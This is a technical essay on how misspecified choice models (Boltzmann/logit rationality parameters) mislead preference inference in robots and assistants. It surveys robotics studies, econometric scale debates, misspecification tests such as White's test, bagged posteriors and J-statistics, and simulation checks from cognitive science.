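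People had trouble with the table task for a different reason. The model adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal path drops straight to the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural. One such demonstration left the robot unsure about θ even though the right feature was on its list.

### When θ stays uncertain

The body-avoidance demonstrations best support treating a wide posterior as a sign that the model is wrong. The model lacked the relevant motive, and a single demonstration left the posterior over θ spread almost evenly over all 19 weightings. An assistant that asked a question whenever θ was uncertain would correctly have asked one here.

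However, the posterior was wide because the robot began with equal probabilities for all weightings, and a demonstration that it could explain only with a very low β left them almost unchanged. If the robot had started with a narrow posterior from earlier sessions, an equally uninformative demonstration would have left it narrow. The spread in θ is also partly a result of low β, so an alarm based on that spread is an indirect check on β, which the flag measures directly.

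Whether the spread lasts depends on the pseudo-true β. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product β × θ, which can be called the effective weights. With θ at unit length, β is the length of the effective weights and θ is their direction. As choices accumulate, the posterior for the effective weights closes in on their pseudo-true value. If that value is zero, it has no direction, and θ never settles. If it is anything other than zero, it has a direction, and the posterior over θ eventually concentrates there. For two weights, with θ written as an angle,

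SD of the angle of θ (in radians) ≈ SD of the effective weights ÷ β

and the numerator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

For the travel assistant, the pseudo-true value is zero only if the flights the user picks are, on average, neither cheaper nor shorter than the ones she turns down. This rarely happens when the model omits a motive, because the missing motive tends to be correlated with something in the model.

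Suppose every pair contains one overnight flight and one daytime flight, and the user always takes the daytime one, regardless of price or duration. The two flights differ by €100 in price and an hour in duration, and which one is cheaper is unrelated to which is longer or overnight. The table shows what happens when the overnight flight is the longer one in half of the pairs, slightly more than half, or most of them.

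| Overnight flight is the longer one in | Pseudo-true β | SD of the angle of θ after 100 choices | After 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0 | θ never settles | θ never settles |
| 55% of pairs | 0.2 | about 60° | 6° |
| 80% of pairs | 1.4 | 10° | 1° |

In the last row, 100 choices are enough for the assistant to infer with confidence that she wants short flights and does not care about price. It could then book her a short overnight flight, which she refuses to take. The posterior over θ is narrow, and β is higher than the value of 1 that many systems assume by default, so neither gives a warning. With a correlation as weak as in the middle row, θ stays uncertain for a long time, and no traveller will book 10,000 flights. A wide posterior could be somewhat useful in practice as a warning there, but β would be low as well.

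The robot made the mistake in the last row after a single demonstration. In the study's third scenario, participants stood in a different place, and some of them kept the cup away from their body along a path that also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred, with high β, that they wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced a low β and a spread-out posterior over θ. Pooling everyone's data lowered β compared with the laptop task, but the posterior still favoured protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues call this a clear limitation. More varied demonstrations help because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all. Models with more features need more demonstrations because they allow more wrong explanations.

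They also concede that a low β cannot show whether the list of features is incomplete or the Boltzmann rule is wrong.

A low rationality estimate has a clear advantage when the posterior over θ is narrow, wrong and poorly supported. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied robots that help a person steer an arm towards the object she seems to be reaching for. Such systems usually fix the rationality parameter β at 1 and compare the goals in their model. The researchers steered a simulated arm along the best path to a goal outside the model. The robot's probability for one of the modelled goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong object.

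Their alternative estimates a separate β for each known goal:

β for a goal = (time steps so far × dimensions of the action) ÷ (2 × extra cost of the person's path compared with the best path to that goal)

The estimate stayed low for every known goal, so a robot that used it would have left the person in control. When she steered towards a known goal instead, the estimate for that goal rose as she moved. The β values showed that even the goal the probabilities ranked highest was a poor explanation. This analysis covered only one path, but the rescaling in Bayes' rule can have the same effect whenever every known goal fits badly.

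A single β can also hide a problem with one feature. Suppose the user compares prices carefully on her phone but never scrolls down to the durations, although she does care about them. The flights she picks are no shorter on average than the ones she rejects, so the assistant becomes confident that duration hardly matters to her. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature. If the β for duration is near zero, every value of the duration weight gives her choices nearly the same probability, so they provide almost no information about that weight. Its posterior can then stay wide, but only because the designers allowed for inattention in the model.

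Merker and colleagues identify the neglected features by how much each feature varies between demonstrations, rather than by that width. People tend to hold steady what they are paying attention to, so the method compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either attended to the feature or ignored it. High variation could also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot names it and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. The method works only for features already on the robot's list.

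Later in the year, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested width more directly. A standard method for learning preferences asks whichever question should reduce the posterior's uncertainty the most, so it would have asked about the neglected features if the posterior had been wide for them. Instead, the paper describes the posterior as misleading for those features. The researchers flattened it there and concentrated it near zero for features that a language model judged irrelevant. In simulation, this recovered the person's preferences better than the standard method did, by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 30.8% in the most favourable case. Changing the posterior only for the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that false confidence about the neglected ones caused much of the problem.

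### Physical corrections

A robot learning from demonstrations can compute its posterior afterwards, but a person who pushes a moving arm expects it to respond at once. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) devised a fast estimator of β for this purpose in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, and the 2020 paper reuses both the estimator and the experiments on corrections.

The estimator does not need to know θ. It assumes that a person who wants to change some feature will do so with as little effort as possible. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, and then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. The estimate is

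β̂ = k ÷ (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push))

where effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is a constant that sets how much effort matters. The formula comes from maximising the likelihood, which is proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ × extra effort).

Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and lowering the cup by a few centimetres takes an effort of at least 4. If someone pushes almost straight down with an effort of 4.5, the rationality estimate β̂ is 7. If she pushes mostly sideways, perhaps to move the arm away from herself, she might lower the cup by the same amount with an effort of 11, which makes β̂ 0.5. Pushing sideways is a strange way to lower the cup, so she was probably trying to do something else.

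With this likelihood, a flat prior and k = 7, the posterior for β has a standard deviation equal to 47% of its mean for any push. The standard deviation is 4.2 for the downward push and 0.3 for the sideways one, so the posterior is narrower for the sideways push, which the model explains worse. The posterior for log β has the same width for both pushes.

To test the estimator, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm once per run, by changing the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its tilt. They then computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), and close to zero otherwise.

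The test compares averages, but a robot has to judge each push separately. By the usual conversion, an F value of this size means that whether the robot knows the feature explains only about 2% of the variation in β̂ that the other factors leave unexplained. That probably understates how well β̂ separates the two kinds of push, because a few very efficient pushes can produce enormous estimates and inflate the variation. But estimates for corrections of known features also varied widely, since some people push awkwardly even when the robot has the right model.

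The researchers fitted one distribution to the estimates from pushes that concerned a known feature and another to the rest, instead of using a fixed threshold. The robot compares a new estimate with both distributions to get the probability that the push concerned something in its model. The higher that probability, the more it changes its weights. Its judgement of fit therefore depends partly on labelled examples, where the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. The travel assistant would need similar examples, such as flight choices that past users had explained.

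In the user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. It either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks its model lacked the feature that people had to correct. One version of the robot always learned in full from a push, and the other used the β estimate. The researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand, so that everyone taught the same thing, and measured regret, the difference in features between the desired path and the one the robot took.

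When the feature was missing from the model, the version that estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the feature was in the model, the two versions had almost the same regret (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution apparently did little harm. Participants reported less unintended learning with the β estimate, but they did not find the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This makes sense, because disregarding a push the robot cannot explain prevents unintended learning without teaching the robot what the person wanted.

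In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when the β estimate for a push falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for several recorded movements that illustrate the missing feature. It learns the feature from these movements, adds it to the model with a weight of zero, and then updates the weights using the original push. An assistant could likewise respond to a low β by asking what else matters to the user about a flight. Asking how she trades off price against duration would help little, since the missing motive is neither of these.

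### Faster inference

Recent work has made it practical to infer β for several people at once. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a joint posterior over a person's goal and β, much as the earlier robots did. To predict where the person will walk, the system draws 8,192 combinations of goal and β from this posterior and simulates a path for each combination on a graphics processor. With five values of β and ten possible goals, a forecast for one person takes about 0.008 seconds, up to 300 times faster than a simple version of the same method on an ordinary processor. With five people in the room, the system produced 11 forecasts per second, and a wheeled robot drove among the people at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

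These experiments test speed and show that a robot can navigate with the forecasts. They do not compare inferred β with fixed β or measure whether β falls when someone heads for an unlisted goal. Lu and colleagues report several near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. A low β should make the robot more careful when there is such a mismatch, but they do not report β at those moments. Some people also changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not allow for. The system resets its beliefs to equal probabilities whenever someone leaves a goal, so a wide posterior at those moments results from a programmed rule and is not evidence of how well the model fits.

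## Noise and missing motives in econometric choice models

A robot that infers a low β cannot tell a careless person from one whose motive is missing from its model. Economists face the same ambiguity when they study how people choose routes, phones or medical tests, and have argued about it for decades. They fit nearly the same formula that the travel assistant uses, but interpret the randomness in it differently.

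### Scale and error variance

In a random utility model, a person always picks the option she values most. Her choices look random only because the analyst cannot observe everything she values. The model splits her utility into two parts:

utility = modelled utility + error

The error stands for whatever the analyst left out, which can include motives, moods and slips of attention. If the errors are independent across options and follow the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann rule. Economists call this the logit model, and its scale takes the place of β.

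When the user compares two flights, only the difference between their errors matters. Its standard deviation is 1.81/β, so a larger error variance means a smaller scale β. If €100 is worth 1 unit of utility, factors outside the model typically shift the comparison by the equivalent of €181 at β = 1 and about €60 at β = 3.

Bobu and colleagues fixed the size of θ, but economists usually set the scale, β, to 1. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that adopting this convention amounts to saying that only the product β × θ can be estimated. The ratios between weights do not depend on the scale. A user who loses 1 unit of utility per €100 spent and 0.8 per hour spent will pay €80 to save an hour, whatever her β.

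An analyst can choose another convention, such as measuring utility in euros, and the error's standard deviation then varies inversely with the original price coefficient. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, used two sets of survey data to show that the parameters researchers report can change with such arbitrary decisions. They also found published papers whose authors had overlooked this.

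### How an omitted motive shrinks the coefficients

Suppose the user also cares about departure times. Across the pairs she sees, this preference adds a normally distributed amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, to the utility difference. The amount is unrelated to price or duration. The true coefficient on the modelled utility difference is 1.

If the designers leave departure times out, this amount becomes part of the error, whose standard deviation rises from 1.81 to √(1.81² + 2²) = 2.70. But the logit formula holds the error's standard deviation at 1.81, so it can accommodate the extra variation only through a smaller coefficient, roughly 1.81/2.70 = 0.67. The combined error does not quite have the shape that the formula assumes, and a closer approximation is

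1 / √(1 + 0.35 × 2²) ≈ 0.65

The limit depends on which pairs she sees. If the modelled utilities differ by 1 in every pair, the limit is 0.61. The standard error, which is the econometric counterpart of the posterior's width, is about 0.21 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000, and keeps falling towards zero. After 10,000 choices, a 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.65 and excludes the true value of 1. With 100 choices and no missing motive, the standard error would have been 0.23, so leaving out departure times makes the estimate look slightly more precise.

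This surprises people who are used to linear regression, where omitting a variable unrelated to the others adds noise but does not bias their coefficients. In *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025) simulated patients' measurements with a model that has one equation for the average and another for the spread. Leaving age out of the equation for the average biased the estimates of the spread. Leaving it out of the equation for the spread made the estimates of the average less precise but did not bias them. A logit model does not estimate the spread separately, so the spread affects its coefficients.

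*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (Gotthardt and Steglich, 2026) discusses the same problem in models of how friendships form, which use a version of the logit formula. It recommends comparing effects on probabilities, which tend to be more stable than coefficients when the list of variables changes. The flight example shows why. Averaged over departure times, the user picks the better flight about 65% of the time when the difference is 1, and the model with the shrunken coefficient also predicts 65%, so its forecasts are good as long as the mix of departure times stays the same. But if both flights leave at the same hour, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and the model still predicts 65%.

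A missing motive that is independent of price and duration also shrinks their coefficients by about the same factor, so the assistant still infers that an hour is worth roughly €80 to her. It would rank flights correctly on price and duration but underestimate how decisive she is. A motive correlated with price or duration does more harm because it also changes the ratio of the coefficients, as it did for the user who always took the daytime flight.

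### The dispute over scale heterogeneity

Some people's choices follow a model much more closely than others' do, and economists disagree about what can be learned from this. A simple logit model gives everyone the same weights, while a mixed logit lets the weights vary from person to person, usually along a bell curve for each feature. Jordan Louviere and others argued that much of this variation is in scale, meaning that all of a person's weights are proportionally smaller if her choices are more random.

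Fiebig, Keane and colleagues tested the idea in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2007) with a model that allows both kinds of variation. They compared it with a mixed logit and a model in which only the scale varies, using ten sets of survey data about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two measures that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale did best in all ten, the general model in seven and the scale-only model in three. These models better described people who decided almost entirely on one feature and people who seemed to choose nearly at random.

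Variation in scale alone also accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical and phone choices than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that differences in scale between people matter more when the products are complicated. But a survey about a complicated product may also leave out more of what people care about, and if some people care about the omitted things more than others do, their estimated scales will differ in the same way. Fiebig and colleagues concede that choices cannot identify the error's standard deviation, and that a population that differs only in its errors looks exactly like one whose weights all rise and fall together.

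Hess and Rose argue that the fit improves because multiplying random weights by a random scale produces a more flexible distribution of weights, which usually fits better whether or not anyone's scale varies. Their evidence comes from a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed only in time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihood of four of their models, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

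| How the weights vary between people | Separate random scale? | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, correlated | No | −9,654 |
| Normal distribution, correlated | Yes | −9,347 |
| Lognormal distribution, correlated | No | −9,327 |
| Lognormal distribution, uncorrelated | Yes | −9,326 |

A lognormal distribution, which keeps every weight on the same side of zero, fits best without a separate scale. The 307-point improvement from adding one parameter for varying scale, shown in the first two rows, is therefore weaker evidence that scale varies than it looks. The last two rows are the same model written in two ways, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, and their fits differ only by simulation error. No amount of data could support one version over the other, even though one has large and highly significant variation in scale and the other has none.

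Forcing all the variation into scale can also distort the ratios between weights. When Hess and Rose let only the scale vary, the fit improved by 1,121 points over a simple logit, but the estimated value of an hour fell from about 38 kroner to 9.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale as reflecting how strongly factors outside the model affect a person's choices relative to those inside it, so it covers missing motives as well as carelessness. They argue that a researcher can conclude from a successful test, at most, that the data are compatible with scale being the only reason people's weights rise and fall together. They call this a very weak statement because the test may lack the data to detect other reasons.

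Extra information can help. Hess and Rose do not object to studies that explain differences in scale by measured characteristics of the person or the choice, such as Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere's from 1993. They also suggest combining choices with other evidence, such as answers that indicate how engaged a person was with the survey. The travel assistant could record whether the user opened the details of both flights before choosing. If her β is low even when she opens them, carelessness becomes a less plausible explanation, though she could still be reading them carelessly.

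The spread of tastes in a mixed logit is not a reliable measure of disagreement between people either. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2026) examines why such models fit much better than simple ones but often don't predict better. Suppose half the population picks the first of two options with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. For a single choice by a stranger, the mixed model predicts 0.5, as would a model without taste variation. The mixed model does better on repeated choices, because it gives a probability of 0.82 that a person makes the same choice twice, while the model without variation gives 0.5.

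In both of their case studies, more than 90% of the improvement in fit came from reproducing this resemblance between a person's choices. On records of real choices, with a median of 23 per person, a mixed logit fitted 986 points better than a simple logit. But for new people, it gave the chosen options an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the simple logit. This happened because a mixed logit can match the observed consistency of people's choices only by adjusting the spread of tastes, so it can overstate that spread when its assumptions about tastes are wrong.

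If an assistant used the estimated spread as its prior for a new user, the prior would be too wide because the model is wrong. The alarm argument relies on this effect, but the prior would be just as wide for a user whom the model describes perfectly. Hess and van Cranenburgh also found that the mixed models outperformed the alternatives once they could use some of a person's own earlier choices, as a travel assistant can.

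### White's information matrix test

Since standard errors can shrink to zero around the wrong value, economists use separate tests to check whether a model is correct. Halbert White proposed one of the most general in 1982. It compares the two matrices in the sandwich covariance, D (the curvature) and V (the variance of the slopes). These are equal if the model is correct, so a difference too large to be chance shows that the model is wrong.

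White's original test compares the matrices entry by entry, so a model with many parameters requires many comparisons, which makes a real difference harder to pick out. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, condense the comparison into one or two numbers. With q parameters, one of their tests uses

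log( trace(V⁻¹D) ÷ q )

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If V equals D, V⁻¹D has ones on its diagonal, the trace is q and the result is zero.

They tried their tests on a model that infers which skills a student has from exam answers. They fitted it to 536 students' answers to 15 problems on subtracting fractions, simulated new answers from it, and then fitted versions without one, two or three of the five skills. A deleted skill is much like a missing motive, and the tests had a good chance of detecting it. But each student gave 15 answers, which carry much more information than a single choice between two flights.

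*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites Andrew Chesher's interpretation that, for a logit model, the test checks whether the coefficients vary randomly from one observation to the next. A logit model of a user who weighs price heavily on some days and ignores it on others could fail the test.

The travel assistant can run into a complete blind spot. Take the model in which only β is unknown. Its slope for one choice is d(y − p) and its curvature is d²p(1 − p). Because y is either 0 or 1, a little algebra gives

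squared slope − curvature = d² (1 − 2p)(y − p)

White's test adds this up over all the choices. If d is the same in every pair, then so is p, and the total is a constant times the sum of (y − p). The maximum likelihood estimate of β makes that sum zero, so the test statistic is exactly zero whatever the user chose and however many choices she made. The model therefore passes the test both for the user who refuses night flights and for one who chooses by flipping a weighted coin.

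The test can work if the utility differences vary across pairs. Suppose the utilities differ by 0.5 in half of the pairs and by 5 in the other half, and the better flight is again an overnight one in a random 23% of pairs. She picks the better flight 63% of the time when the difference is small and 77% when it is large. The best-fitting β is 0.25, which predicts 53% and 78%. Her rates rise less with the difference than the model predicts, so D and V differ. But a test with a 5% rate of false alarms would detect the problem only about 30% of the time after 100 choices. It would need about 400 choices to detect it 80% of the time.

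The test can also miss a user who answers out of habit and gives the same answer all four times she sees a pair. If d is constant and the designers treat her 100 answers as separate choices, the statistic is again zero. If they add up the slopes for each pair before squaring them, V is four times as large as D, but they would know to group the answers only if they already suspected the habit.

### The bagged-posterior mismatch index

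White's comparison has a Bayesian version that doesn't require calculating slopes. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, randomly draw a new dataset of the same size from the observed data, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all. They compute the posterior for the new dataset, repeat both steps 50 or 100 times, and average the results to get the bagged posterior.

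Its variance has two parts. One is the ordinary posterior variance, and the other is the amount by which the posterior mean moves from one resampled dataset to the next. In large samples, the second part approaches the sandwich variance. If the model is correct, the two parts are equal, and the bagged posterior has twice the variance of the ordinary one. The mismatch index measures the departure from this factor of two, and in large samples it simplifies to

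mismatch index = 1 − 2 × (ordinary posterior variance ÷ bagged posterior variance)

The index is near 0 when there is no sign of a problem, positive when the ordinary posterior is too narrow, and negative when it is too wide. It would be about 0.98 for the analyst who assumed the measurements had a standard deviation of 1 when it was really 10.

The index also responds to some problems with the prior. In simulated regressions with 50 observations, Huggins and Miller found that it could flag a model that treated a curved relationship as straight, but also a correct model whose prior made the true parameter very unlikely. When the bagged variance is smaller than the ordinary one, which should not happen in theory, they report no value, because the cause could be either a severe mismatch or a posterior with several peaks.

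This method uses the width of a posterior to check a model, but it needs two widths and the factor that should relate them, because neither width alone would reveal the mismatch. The index also fails in the same case as White's test. When every pair has the same utility difference and the night flights appear at random, the two parts of the variance are equal, and the index is zero even for the user who refuses night flights.

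### Irrelevant alternatives and the J-statistic

Other tests check a specific consequence of the model. In a logit model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the user prefers to fly overnight on half of her trips and by day on the other half, and the flights are otherwise equally good. With one flight of each kind, she takes each half the time. If the airline adds a second, nearly identical overnight flight, the logit model predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time, but she still takes the daytime flight on half of her trips and splits the rest between the two overnight flights.

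Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden turned this property into a test in the 1980s. The analyst estimates the model on the full set of options and again after removing some of them, then checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. The test might well reveal that the assistant's model is missing something about night flights. But it needs at least three options at a time, so an assistant that only ever shows pairs cannot use it.

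The J-statistic is more general. It applies whenever a model makes more predictions than it has parameters to adjust, so that it could fail to match them all. Suppose the user chooses between equally expensive flights that differ in duration by one, two, three or four hours. The assistant has so much data that it knows exactly how often she takes the shorter flight in each case: 77%, 87%, 91% and 93% of the time. The first hour saved matters most to her, but the model assumes that every hour counts equally:

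log-odds of taking the shorter flight = weight × hours saved

Her actual log-odds are 1.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.6. The model fits them best with a weight of 0.74, which gives 0.74, 1.49, 2.23 and 2.97. J is the sum of the squared gaps, here 0.52, though analysts can count some gaps more heavily than others. With unlimited data, the ordinary posterior for the weight has zero width, and J is the only remaining evidence that the model is wrong.

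### Intervals that widen with the misfit

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, use J to construct an interval that stays wide when a model fits badly, even with unlimited data. Its centre is the pseudo-true value, here 0.74. With k predictions and p parameters,

half-width = t × √(J ÷ (k − p)) × σ

where t is a critical value of Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom, and σ depends on how sharply the misfit grows as the weight moves away from its best value. In the example, k is 4, p is 1, t is 3.18 and σ is 0.183, so the 95% interval is 0.74 ± 0.24. This is the same calculation as an ordinary regression interval, with the model's errors in place of random noise.

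A more traditional approach is to assume an upper limit on the total error and report every parameter value consistent with that limit. Economists call these values the identified set. Andrews and colleagues show that, oddly, this set shrinks as J grows. J measures the visible part of the error, and the rest is hidden because it shifts the estimate without affecting the fit. Under a fixed limit, a larger J leaves less room for hidden error. The table applies both methods to the flight example, with a limit of 1 on the total error.

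| J | Half-width of the interval based on J | Half-width of the identified set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Above 1 | Wider still | The set is empty |

An assistant that relied on the identified set would appear most certain just before the data ruled out its assumptions altogether.

The interval based on J behaves much more like the alarm that the second premise describes, but it depends on an assumption about the kind of error. Andrews and colleagues assume that errors of a given total size are equally likely to point in any direction, so the visible part is a fair guide to the hidden part. Their 95% coverage is an average over such errors and may not hold for a particular one. The errors here follow a pattern, because each extra hour saved matters less to the user than the last. If her log-odds flatten out at 3.4 for a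 flight that saves nine hours, the correct weight for that flight is 0.38 per hour, well outside the interval from 0.50 to 0.99.

The paper also shows how a Bayesian posterior could stay wide by itself. The analyst adds an explicit error term to the model, with its own prior. If that prior is normal with a fixed variance, the width of the posterior for the weight doesn't depend on J. If the prior has heavier tails, such as a t distribution, the width can grow in proportion to the square root of J. J sets a minimum for the total error. A thin-tailed prior for small errors implies that the total is barely above this minimum, so the true weight must be close to the pseudo-true one. With heavier tails, the total could be much larger.

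A posterior that settles on the pseudo-true value therefore reflects a belief that the model is almost exactly right, which the analyst keeps even after the data have contradicted it. Andrews and colleagues take a prior under which the errors are vanishingly small and show what happens when they mix in even a little of any prior that allows errors of every size. If J is above zero, the posterior no longer settles on a single value. So the second premise can hold for an assistant whose designers allowed for a wrong model in the right way, but it does not hold for one that only updates β and θ.

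### Models that fit well and measure the wrong quantity

When J is zero, the interval based on it has no width. This is reasonable if the model is correct, but a model can match every observed choice rate and still be wrong about what it measures.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard method for estimating the effect of a treatment. Suppose a health service offers a treatment to randomly chosen people, and some of them decline. An economist can compare those who received an offer with those who did not and, under the usual assumptions, estimate the average effect on people who took the treatment because of the offer. If the treatment helps these people more than it would help others, the estimate will be higher than the average effect on everyone. But with one random offer and one unknown effect, the model always fits perfectly, so J is zero whether or not the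 two averages differ. Andrews and colleagues call this kind of error econometric misspecification, and distinguish it from statistical misspecification, which shows up in the data.

The travel assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose the user does not mind time in the air but hates waiting in airports. On her usual routes, flights take longer only because they have longer layovers. Her log-odds of choosing a flight rise by exactly 0.8 for every hour it saves, so the model fits perfectly. The assistant concludes that she dislikes long journeys, and every further choice on these routes narrows its posterior. Then she books a trip to another continent, where two flights cost the same. One takes 13 hours nonstop, and the other takes 12 hours, including a two-hour layover. The assistant recommends the second, although she would prefer the first.

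## How cognitive scientists check a fitted model of choice

A model can reproduce every choice rate it was fitted to and still represent a traveller's hatred of airport waits as a hatred of long journeys. Psychologists face this problem whenever they fit a model to people's choices in the laboratory. They guard against it mainly by simulating choices from the fitted model and checking whether these resemble the real ones, including in ways that the fitting did not guarantee.

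### What a low inverse temperature can mean

Many of these experiments ask people to choose repeatedly between slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use a standard model of this task, in which a person keeps an estimate of each machine's value and corrects it after every outcome:

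new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1. The person then picks a machine by the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule. Its parameter β, which psychologists call the inverse temperature, plays the same role as the scale in a logit model.

A low β means that the estimated values predict the choices poorly. The simplest explanation is that the participant responded at random, as some do when they press buttons without engaging with the task. *Developmental Changes in Learning* (2017), a review, describes another explanation, which is that people deliberately pick an option that looks worse in order to learn more about it. A traveller who tries an unfamiliar airline may be exploring in this way, but she would look careless to an assistant that knows only price and duration.

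The fitted model can also leave out a process that affects the user's choices. Suppose the user has β = 3 and the flights in every pair differ in utility by 1, but she favours whichever flight is at the top of the screen, as if being there added 1 to its utility. She almost always picks the better flight when it is at the top, and picks it half the time when it is at the bottom. If each position is equally common, she picks the better flight 75% of the time, so a model that omits her habit estimates β at 1.1. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a similar bias towards one side. Leaving the bias out of the fitted model made the estimates of both β and the learning rate much worse, because the fit treated a systematic habit as noise.

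Changes in attention or strategy have a similar effect. Psychologists use the word lapses for errors that people make at a constant rate, however easy the choice. Say the user again has β = 3 but clicks at random on one pair in ten. Half of her pairs differ by 1 and half by 5. She picks the better flight 91% of the time in the close pairs and 95% in the lopsided ones. The best-fitting β is only about 0.9, because a high β makes errors in lopsided pairs almost impossible. The fitted model then predicts that she picks the better flight in 71% of the close pairs, instead of 91%.

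*Dynamic noise estimation* (2024) addresses this by letting the noise level vary and identifying stretches of choices that random responding explains better than the learned values do. The model then treats each choice in such a stretch as at least as probable as a coin toss, which limits its effect on the other parameters. This improves the estimates but does not explain why the person stopped following the modelled values. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021) argues that even lapses can be purposeful exploration.

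### Simulation and recovery before the real data

Wilson and Collins recommend simulating every candidate model before running an experiment. If two models produce the same behaviour across their plausible parameter values, the experiment needs to change. The designers of the travel assistant would learn from this step that, when the utility difference is 1 in every pair, a user with β = 3 who lapses on one pair in ten behaves like an attentive user with β = 2.3. They could tell the two users apart by varying the utility difference across pairs.

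The next step is parameter recovery. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates choices from them, fits the same model to those choices and checks whether the estimates match the original values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the slot-machine model, with 1,000 choices each time. They recovered β well between about 1 and 10 and less well outside that range, where some estimates of the learning rate were also inaccurate. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) reports the same difficulty at very low values of β, where choices are nearly random. At high values, the problem is the same as with the perfectly consistent user discussed earlier, because the simulated user may make no mistakes. With 100 pairs, a utility difference of 1 and β = 5, this happens in about half of the runs.

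Parameter recovery can catch programming errors, too few choices, uninformative pairs and parameters that trade off against each other, such as the weights for price and duration when every hour saved costs €50. All of these except programming errors also make a posterior wide under a correct model. Posterior width and parameter recovery both concern how precisely the choices would determine the parameters if the model were true.

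A recovery study can't reveal that the model is false, because the researcher generates the data from the model, which makes the model true of those data. The real user's choices play no part, so the result would be the same if she chose by flipping a coin. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the mind is probably much more complex than any model researchers could write down.

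Model recovery extends the exercise to several models. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits all of them to each dataset and counts how often the model that generated the data comes out best. Wilson and Collins tried this with five models of the slot-machine task. One responded at random, another repeated rewarded choices and switched after unrewarded ones, the third learned the value of each option, the fourth tended to repeat recent choices, and the last combined the third and fourth. When the simulations included a lot of noise, the random model always came out best on its own data, but the combined model came out best on its own data only 30% of the time.

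They also calculated how likely the winning model was to be the true one, assuming that all five models were equally likely beforehand. The probability was 97% when the combined model won and 54% when the random model won. A researcher who concluded from a win for the random model that a participant was responding at random would therefore have been wrong almost half the time, even though the true model was among the five. This is a good reason to be cautious about low β estimates, since structured behaviour can look random when it is noisy enough.

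### Fitting, comparing and simulating again

Once the real data are in, the researcher fits each model and compares them. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood at the best fit + number of parameters × log(number of choices)

A lower score is better, and the second term penalises flexibility. The comparison can detect a model that fits worse than a rival, or one whose extra parameters do not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, but not a fault that all the candidates share.

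Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017), object that researchers often stop there. In their survey of about 300 studies from leading journals, up to 82% of those that used computational models reported no simulations from them. To show what can go wrong, they use an artificial learner that had to find out which of two symbols paid off 80% of the time and which 20%. The symbols swapped roles after 15 trials. A model that ignored rewards and tended to repeat the previous choice fitted better than one that repeated rewarded choices and switched after unrewarded ones.

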